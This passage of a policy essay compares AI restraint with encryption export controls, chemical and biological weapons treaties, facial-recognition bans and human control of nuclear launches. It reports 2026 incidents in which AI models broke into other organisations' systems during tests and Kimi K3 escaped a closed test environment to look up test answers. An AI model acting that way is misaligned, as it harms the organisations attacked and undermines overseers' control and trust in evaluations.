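The closest precedent for controlling software is the American attempt to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. That length allows about a trillion possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student with about 120 computers broke a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys until one worked.

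By then stronger encryption had spread. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program that soon appeared on computers overseas. Federal investigators pursued him for three years but brought no charges. In 1997 PGP's publishers printed the code of a new version in books, because the export rules didn't cover printed text, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors who could sell better products. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

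The export controls did slow the spread of strong encryption. They lasted almost nine years after PGP's release, not five as Mechanize's essay has it, and many foreign customers used software with weak encryption during that time. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use the old, weak encryption.

Encryption was harder to contain than AI training is now, because anyone with an ordinary computer and the code could use it. Someone who steals the method for training a frontier model still needs the chips. If encryption had needed a data centre, the government might have controlled it for much longer. Published weights are more like the encryption program PGP, because anyone can copy them, although the largest models need a few expensive chips to run.

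American researchers would probably go to court if the government forbade them to publish better training methods. In a similar challenge to encryption export rules, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code was speech, which the US Constitution protects. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the government relaxed the rules before the courts settled the matter. The government does restrict some nuclear weapons information, so limits on AI research are conceivable, but AI research has far more civilian uses and a much larger community that already publishes openly.

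### How long could control of compute last?

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four look reversible, such as AI companies gaining political influence or a government refusing inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing chips. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new ways of making AI more capable without much training compute, and a dangerous model being developed, being released or spreading on its own. All five involve knowledge or models, which no one can take back once others have them. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the history of encryption supports the general pattern.

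Barnett recommends that governments act early, since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. They could track existing chips, build tamper-resistant location checks into new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would not stop AI development, but they would make a later halt easier to enforce.

Such measures could delay a cheat until training takes less compute. The largest known training run would take 100,000 H100s about two months at peak speed, or 200,000 chip-months. If inspectors can find every cluster of more than 1,000 chips, a cheat willing to run 1,000 chips for a year has 12,000 chip-months. The compute needed to match the largest run would then have to fall about 17-fold before the cheat could do it. The table shows how many years would pass before the cheat could start such a run.

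| Yearly gain from better methods | Cheat has 1,000 chips | Cheat has 100 chips | Cheat has 1,000 chips, and a dangerous model needs 100 times today's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 4.7 years | 6.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 60 times | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

The calculation assumes that inspectors find all the larger clusters. A government that had hidden 10,000 chips could repeat today's largest training run in 20 months with today's methods. That is a small fraction of the number of chips that smugglers have probably taken into China. Ten groups of 1,000 chips spread across a country might do the same if distributed training works well enough. Keeping count of chips therefore matters as much as slowing research at first, and slowing research matters more each year.

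Without limits on research, controls on compute would probably work for about one to seven years. Barnett warns that governments would need such limits to hold AI back for more than a few months. That fits the fastest estimates of progress, or a case in which a dangerous model is not far beyond today's. At the slowest estimated rate, governments might have several years. Even then, someone evading the controls with a single H100 could begin to match today's largest training run after about nine years, so controls on chips alone could not sustain the decades-long halt that MIRI wants.

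## Gradual progress and the missing place to stop

Controls on chips help only if governments apply them before someone trains a dangerous model. But officials who halt development early have to explain why they are doing it now, when people find the latest model useful and the next will be only slightly better.

### Small steps

Suppose a country develops a technology step by step, and each step brings a gain of 1 unit. The first step has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophic loss of 100 units, the second a 0.2% chance, and so on. The first step is well worth taking, since its expected loss is only 0.1 units. At the tenth step the expected loss equals the gain, and at every later step it exceeds the gain. The country should stop after the tenth step, having run a total risk of about 5%.

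But nothing marks the tenth step as the last good one. The eleventh offers the same gain for an expected loss of 1.1 units, and nobody can estimate such risks that precisely. With a margin of error of half a percentage point, the sixteenth step is the first that the country can be confident isn't worth its risk. By then it has already taken about an 11% risk of catastrophe. If steps 11 to 20 came as a single package, the choice would be easy, because a gain of 10 units isn't worth a 14% chance of catastrophe.

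Uncertainty alone does the country fairly little harm here, because the steps just after the tenth are only slightly bad. Who decides matters more. A company that keeps the whole gain but would bear only half the loss continues to the twentieth step, which brings the total risk to about 19%.

These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the main advantage of gradual progress, which is that people can learn from each step. *Technology Speed Limits* treats that learning as a reason not to pause too early. A technology that arrives all at once is easier to refuse, but anyone who builds it anyway has no weaker version to learn from. Small steps are safer only if the early ones show signs of danger and somebody acts on them.

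### Products along the way

The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961, after about 15 years of work. Nobody lost a product they were using, because such an aircraft is useless until it can fly. AI developers, by contrast, sell each model and use the income to help pay for the next.

It is also harder to define what people would be refusing. AI Impacts points out that everyone soon recognises a nuclear power station under construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. AI is so loosely defined that regulators may struggle to write a rule that covers only the dangerous kind. Human cloning has a much clearer boundary, since a cloned child either exists or doesn't.

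The public sees a new model when a company releases it, but by then it may be too late to stop. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. One of them was still unreleased, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

### Accidents and scandals

Gradual progress has no obvious point at which to stop, though an accident can create one. People concerned about AI often hope for a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that changes what people are willing to restrict.

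Nuclear power has had several warning shots. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power. AI Impacts reports that the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Germany, which had dropped an earlier plan to phase out its reactors, decided after Fukushima to close them all by 2022. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation from the Fukushima accident, so a warning shot needn't kill many people to change policy.

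The American record is different. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* cites this as evidence that the public can react quickly and push officials to act, though it says the resulting reforms of the nuclear regulator were not very effective.

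But the American industry was in trouble long before the accident. Protesters had stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023) describes how costs began to climb in the early 1970s and long delays became common, before any of the famous accidents. The 35-year gap in successful new construction had begun by 1978.

Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, and reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s. This restraint came by degrees, and nobody had to name a date on which to stop. That is a good reason to doubt that restraint always needs a recognisable stopping place.

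AI could meet similar resistance. Data centres were an issue in major American races before the 2026 midterm elections, and each one needs a site, which opponents can try to block. Construction delays would make computing more expensive, but they wouldn't limit what a model could do, and better methods would keep reducing the number of chips a model needs.

In medicine, a scandal gave lawmakers an occasion to set limits. The Tuskegee study had run for 40 years when a journalist exposed it in 1972, and two years later Congress passed a law requiring ethics boards to review much government-funded research on people. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the study, although the Tuskegee doctors deceived their patients and volunteers in a Covid challenge trial would have known the risks.

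AI Impacts could not tell whether such events cause restraint or merely give existing opponents something memorable to cite. The nuclear cases suggest how both can be true. A famous accident is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, since the American slowdown began without one and France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power despite Chernobyl. Before Fukushima, Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and a government that included the Green Party had once adopted a slow phase-out. Fukushima probably did more to decide when Germany would act than to create the opposition.

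Campaigners can't count on an accident producing the response they want. AI Impacts thinks Chernobyl made a strong case for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. The response also varied by country. Italy gave up its reactors, while neighbouring France kept running dozens and China is still building more. If one country gave up advanced AI after an accident, others could still build the system it feared.

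### The AI incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, the public learned that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI disclosed the first incident, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported others.

Similar warnings had attracted much less attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August, lists several since November 2025. In one, an attacker used AI models to help steal hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies. The essay suggests that the July incident drew more attention partly because it made a good story and partly because the company responsible said it mattered. If that is right, the amount of harm an incident causes is a poor predictor of whether it will change policy.

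American politicians reacted within days. By 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would also require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee and 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. On 11 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings.

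*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI on 29 September, asking a California court to forbid the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. At a Senate hearing the next day, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing down would let China take the lead.

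OpenAI paused some of its training in August and promised new safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that under its existing rules, OpenAI had already promised to "halt further development" of any model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The July attack seemed to Platformer to meet the definition of a critical capability in hacking. OpenAI didn't reply when asked whether the model qualified, and told another outlet that it was still reviewing the incident. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the company had reached the stopping point in its own rules.

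Meanwhile, development and releases continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after OpenAI's disclosure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI partly stopped testing another model, the then-unreleased Astra, in August, but has since released it as GPT-6 Astra. In late September, Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) found that calls for federal action had produced little.

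The incidents may even have helped to sell AI. Lawfare argues that OpenAI turned a crisis into publicity for the power of its models. Unlike a reactor meltdown, a successful break-in can promote the technology because it is evidence that the model is capable.

Public opinion on the speed of AI hardly changed. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov polls (2026) found 71% in early May, on a similar question, and 65% around the start of June. YouGov's late-July poll (2026), days after OpenAI's disclosure, found 63%. The figure was 64% in late September, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Pollsters word their questions differently, but YouGov's June and July figures are well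 within the margin of error of each other.

Politicians therefore seem to have acted on an existing worry when an incident gave them the occasion. The incidents don't seem to have created much new public opposition, though opinion could have shifted in ways the poll questions missed. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, though a change that small could be chance. In the September poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so the polls support a slower pace more than a general halt.

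*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a warning shot will do little by itself to change a race. Roughly, suppose your project has a chance *p* of building a safe system, your rival's has a chance *q*, and an unsafe system would do everyone an amount of harm *D*. The expected harm to you is (1 − *p*)*D* if you finish first and (1 − *q*)*D* if your rival does, so finishing first reduces it by (*p* − *q*)*D*. If the two projects are equally safe, this reduction is zero however large *D* is. If you think yours is safer, learning that a disaster would be worse than you thought gives you more reason to hurry.

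This reasoning compares finishing first with finishing second and leaves out the option of stopping together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that there is more room for cooperation when people expect more harm from uncontrolled AI, though it accepts that concern doesn't necessarily lead to policy. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, an incident could persuade a sceptical leader to match a rival's restraint, but it could also speed up the race if neither side expects the other to stop.

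In the race model, a severe enough warning shot could also matter by making developers liable for harm. In the small-steps example, a company that had to pay for all the damage would stop at the tenth step instead of the twentieth. Hawley's suggestion might therefore achieve more than public alarm, although no company could pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeded its assets.

### Automated research as a line

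The senior AI employees who signed July's statement wanted help slowing automated AI development in particular. The point at which AI systems can do AI research by themselves is an attractive place to stop, because each step after that could make the next arrive sooner, leaving people less time to notice a danger and respond.

But automation also happens gradually. Suppose AI does a share *a* of research tasks instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 90% to 95%, which raises it from 10 to 20 times the original. Experts could easily disagree by five percentage points about how much of the work AI was doing. In practice the gains would be smaller, since experiments need time and computing power, but there would still be no obvious jump.

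Automated research may be an important threshold, but outsiders would also find it hard to recognise. A company can automate its research with the same models it sells to programmers, or with one it hasn't released. It doesn't have to launch a product or put up a distinctive building.

Governments could instead draw an artificial line that inspectors can check, such as a numerical limit or a rule that a person must approve every large experiment. Developers would complain, perhaps correctly, that the next step was safe, but the line doesn't have to be exactly right. In the example of small steps, the country loses about 1 unit if the company stops five steps too early, and more than 4 if it continues to the twentieth step.

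## Bans on particular uses and capabilities

Governments can forbid a harmful use of AI, or keep a dangerous capability out of AI models, and let all other AI development continue. But society loses little from such a ban only if people can keep the useful applications, and the ban is enforceable only if someone can distinguish them from the harmful one.

### Telling harmful uses from useful ones

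Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone can't make a ban fail. Much depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections. Heavy guns and armour made a battleship hard to pass off as a cargo ship, and foreign intelligence services could find out what shipyards were building.

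How widely a technology is used also matters, because inspectors of a widely used one may learn more than they came to check. An enrichment plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and nobody can tell which from a photograph. Governments still admit inspectors, partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. By the 1980s, satellites posed both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and American officials feared that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

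A technology can become easier to control as it develops. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The two countries then agreed to missile limits that did not require inspections.

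General-purpose AI is currently hard to restrict for the same reasons as satellites. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief. Inspectors who examined a model closely enough to learn how its owner uses it might also learn trade or military secrets. Governments could instead ban certain acts, such as attacking a power grid. Victims usually notice an attack even if nobody saw the preparations, but officials could respond only after the damage was done.

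### Germs, chemicals and lasers

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Whether work is allowed depends on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This wording also covers organisms that scientists have learned to engineer since 1972. But the treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

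The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it. From the mid-1970s Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, developed weapons under the cover of medical research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the details of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

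Negotiators later spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against germ warfare. The talks on anti-satellite weapons failed for much the same reason.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also relies on a purpose test, but it adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and an organisation to check compliance. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research. Schedule 2 includes an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in ink. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because factories need large amounts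 of it to make plastics. Companies report production above set amounts, and inspectors visit some plants.

Inspectors use the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules to decide where to look, and the purpose test covers whatever the schedules leave out. In 2018 attackers in England used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy. Novichoks were not on any schedule then, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Member states added them to Schedule 1 the following year.

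By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. That is a far better record than the biological convention's, though Syria is a serious exception. It joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force dropped sarin and chlorine after that. Chlorine isn't on any schedule because towns need it to purify water, so the treaty forbids its use as a weapon but does little to restrict who can obtain it.

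The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is narrower still. It forbids countries to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armed forces may keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable enemy sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. The protocol doesn't provide for inspections or forbid countries to build or own blinding weapons.

Governments banned blinding lasers after working models existed but before they had spread. In 1995 a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted version, which it cancelled that autumn. No army is known to have used such weapons widely since. The protocol is probably part of the reason, but armies gave up very little, because they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier and kept every laser they already relied on.

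### Forbidding uses of AI

As with anthrax, the legality of some uses of AI under the European Union's AI Act depends on their purpose and setting. Since February 2025 the Act has banned a short list of practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The banned practices include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may use the same software on its customers if it follows other rules.

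The bans in the EU's AI Act are strictest where European governments and companies had least to lose, as with social scoring, which few of them depended on. But police forces wanted live facial recognition in public places, and the final law lets them use it to search for kidnapping victims, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in certain serious crimes, usually with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

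On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a further ban, on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Hardly anyone loses a legitimate product, and an app that advertises this service is easy to identify. General-purpose systems are harder to regulate. In January 2026 the social network X restricted image editing by its chatbot, Grok, after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Regulators can require a company like X to add safeguards, but they have much less power over someone who runs a freely available image model at home.

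American cities have a longer record with bans on police use of facial recognition. San Francisco passed the first in 2019, and others, including Boston and New Orleans, followed in 2020. In 2021 Virginia barred most local police forces from using the technology without the legislature's permission. Boston and San Francisco kept their bans, but Virginia replaced its ban with a set of rules in 2022, and New Orleans, where murders were rising, reversed its own that year.

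Police also found ways around the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which also had a ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that a private camera network in New Orleans had been sending officers live alerts about wanted people, apparently against the rules that had replaced the city's ban.

Companies imposed limits too. Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to American police in June 2020, at first for a year and then indefinitely, but other companies went on supplying them.

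A ban on using a technology is easy to reverse because the technology still exists. A city that lifts its ban on facial recognition can buy a subscription the same week, whereas a country that has destroyed its chemical weapons and factories needs time and money to rebuild them, and inspectors might notice. The facial recognition bans that survived still probably prevented many searches, since officers who have to ask another force to run a search will do so less often than if they could run it themselves.

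### Removing a capability

Developers can also try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related material from the data the model learned from and from the exercises used to refine it, but kept the model's general programming skills. It removed the material because it planned to publish the model's weights.

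Moonshot's own test measures how well a model can exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57 percentage points).

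The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. That would matter to an attacker with only one chance, but attackers can often try again. If a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, two attempts would raise the success rate to 96%. The true figure is probably lower, because the model would tend to fail the same difficult tasks both times.

The cuts probably had a modest effect because hacking requires much the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading code, planning and using tools, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training. The new model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 could already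 carry out such an attack, and K3's licence lets users modify it. Someone with the new model's weights and enough hardware could try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It reported that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts kept Kimi K3.1 Pro below that score, which it would otherwise have beaten. A standard that depends on what other models can do gets looser whenever someone releases a stronger one. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Filtering might lengthen that delay, but only if most developers of strong open models do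 it.

Draft Chinese export rules from October would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft applies its strictest rule to the technology with the fewest legitimate uses. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can write malicious software, find flaws and do much else. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, since more organisations can use them to check old software that nobody else examines.

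### Restricting who can use a capability

Anthropic leaves the capability in the model and controls who can use it. In June 2026 it released one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that anyone could use Fable, but a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on some sensitive topics. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run essential infrastructure. This kind of control works only while the company keeps the model's weights private.

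The arrangement lets defenders use skills that Moonshot tried to remove for everyone, but Anthropic said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they would take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, and dangerous requests are presumably much rarer than that. If the safeguards interrupted 500 of every 10,000 sessions and only one of the 10,000 was dangerous, at least 499 of the interrupted sessions would be harmless.

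Anthropic later published a measure of how much its cybersecurity safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding test, although the two have identical weights. The safeguards accounted for the gap, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Customers therefore lose some useful performance, which a competitor with looser safeguards could offer them.

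The group with access to the less restricted version has also grown. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). There are good reasons to widen access. A researcher developing a vaccine, for example, may need knowledge that the safeguards block. But Anthropic has to vet each new customer, and a thief who stole the weights could ignore the safeguards.

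### Do narrow bans have a better record?

Narrow bans on blinding lasers and chemical stockpiles have had some success, while there is no known case of a successful halt on a general-purpose technology. This is weak evidence for preferring narrow bans, because governments have hardly ever tried to halt a general-purpose technology. Narrow bans also vary greatly in how well they have worked. The Biological Weapons Convention is about as narrow as the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, violated it for almost 20 years.

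A better test is a narrow ban on something governments badly wanted to do. In 1936 the leading naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. They could keep their submarines and still use them against warships, so they seemed to give up little. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and sinking merchant ships was the most valuable thing submarines could do in a long war. Germany abandoned the rule soon after the Second World War began. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

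The submarine rule and the ban on blinding lasers were both narrow, but the submarine rule required a larger sacrifice, which helps to explain why it collapsed while the laser ban has largely held. The sacrifice involved also helps to explain why the EU made exceptions for police and why New Orleans changed its position on facial recognition. Narrow bans probably do better mainly because they tend to require smaller sacrifices, so a narrow ban on a valuable use of AI may do no better than a broad one.

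What a country sacrifices by giving up germ weapons doesn't fully explain the Soviet programme, however. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and thought germ weapons were unreliable. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it valued germ weapons more and could expect to hide them. Inspections are likely to matter most when one side privately thinks the banned weapon is worth having. The convention didn't provide for inspections, and for the most part the new limits on AI don't either.

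### Which dangers narrow bans can address

Bans on use work best against harms that lawmakers can describe in advance and that come from organisations with something to lose. An employer that scans its workers' faces for signs of anger can be found and fined, and its workers can complain. Restrictions on capabilities are more helpful against criminals, who ignore bans on use. Delaying criminals' access to a new hacking capability by even a few months gives software companies time to repair some of the flaws it could exploit.

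Limiting a model's hacking skills could also make it harder for the model to escape its developers' control. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it broke out of a closed test environment and looked up the answers to a test online. Anthropic's customer screening wouldn't prevent such an escape, because a model still has its full capability while the company trains and tests it.

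Neither approach would do much to prevent superintelligence. A ban on a few uses wouldn't stop anyone from training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that current policy concentrates on how people use and release AI and leaves dangerous training runs mostly unregulated. The paper also points out that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss failures nobody has thought of. Developers can filter out only the skills they know to be dangerous, and a sufficiently capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge itself.

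Narrow bans also do little to slow a race between governments. A country that bans social scoring and nudification apps can still build the world's most powerful models, so its rivals have just as much reason to hurry.

A more ambitious form of narrow restraint, like Aguirre's "tool AI", would limit the features that make loss of control possible. Carlsmith points out that developers could also make systems with only short-term goals. He thinks governments are more likely to adopt restraint if it allows harmless uses. But companies already sell agents that work for hours without supervision, so they would give up far more under a limit on autonomy than any army gave up under the ban on blinding lasers.

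## Decisions kept from machines

Nuclear weapons offer the closest precedent for limiting a machine's autonomy. During the Cold War, both superpowers had reasons to let machines order a retaliatory strike and had much of the equipment needed to do it. As far as outsiders know, both kept people in charge of the decision.

### Why automatic retaliation was tempting

A missile launched from the middle of the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take only about ten minutes. In that time, officers have to detect the missile, check that the warning is real and reach the country's leaders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet leaders had even less time than the Americans because they had no radars near the launch sites. They also had to plan for a first strike that killed them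 before they could give an order. An enemy who thought such a strike would work might be tempted to try it, so a machine that retaliated by itself seemed likely to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union mostly solved this problem by building forces that could survive an attack, so its leaders could wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before responding. In one document, planners expected to lose about 85% of their mobile launchers and still destroy 80 targets in the United States with the rest. In peacetime the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. Senior leaders first had to confer over a secure network and send a "preliminary command" to switch it on, and even then they could decide not to launch. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

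### The Dead Hand

A backup system called Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand, covered the possibility that the leaders would die after sending the preliminary command. Its rockets would fly over the country and radio launch orders directly to the missile silos. A reserve command post could launch these rockets only after it had received the preliminary command, confirmed nuclear explosions, and established that the leadership and the main military command post were gone.

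Accounts differ on what happened next. RAND describes an automated system that could launch without real-time orders from the country's leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in Wired, describes one man in a bunker with a launch button. A 2012 profile of the Soviet officer Valery Yarynich in West Hawaii Today mentions a handful of duty officers.

Podvig thinks nobody outside Perimeter knows how much freedom its operators had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on during a crisis after warning the other side. The idea had too little support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. If that is right, the Soviet leadership considered letting a machine make the decision and rejected the idea.

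According to the Wired article, which the blogger Xeno (2009) reposted, the Americans also built rockets that could transmit launch orders and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. They never combined the two into an automatic system because they feared an accident.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures and reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a false alarm. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

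Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and Chatham House cites him as a decision-maker who trusted his "gut feeling". Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers were used to false alarms and would probably have recognised this one as false. They could at most have set in motion the preliminary command, and the leaders would then still have waited for explosions.

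The case is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure than for one man's heroism. It is also evidence against a machine that launches on a warning alone, though not directly against Perimeter, which required actual explosions. A similar false alarm occurred in 1978, when a commander showing a radar station to a visiting official ran a training exercise without telling headquarters. The simulated Chinese attack set off an alarm at every level of command, and officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

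### What nuclear states have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* describes how Beijing avoided direct statements on the subject earlier in 2024, but that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

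The 2022 promise is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement because it also covers the information leaders rely on. Under that statement, AI could assess warnings, recommend a response and prepare missiles, as long as a person made the final choice.

Governments have since repeated these promises more often than they have strengthened them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists a Chinese white paper from November 2025, an Indian statement from February 2026 and a report from May 2026 in which the Trump administration kept the American policy. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) describes a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025, but such resolutions are not binding. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty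 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. According to InDepthNews, Russia also blocked language on AI and nuclear command from drafts of the conference's final document.

According to the American account, the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 covers all "major military actions", not only nuclear ones. But nobody has defined "major", and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

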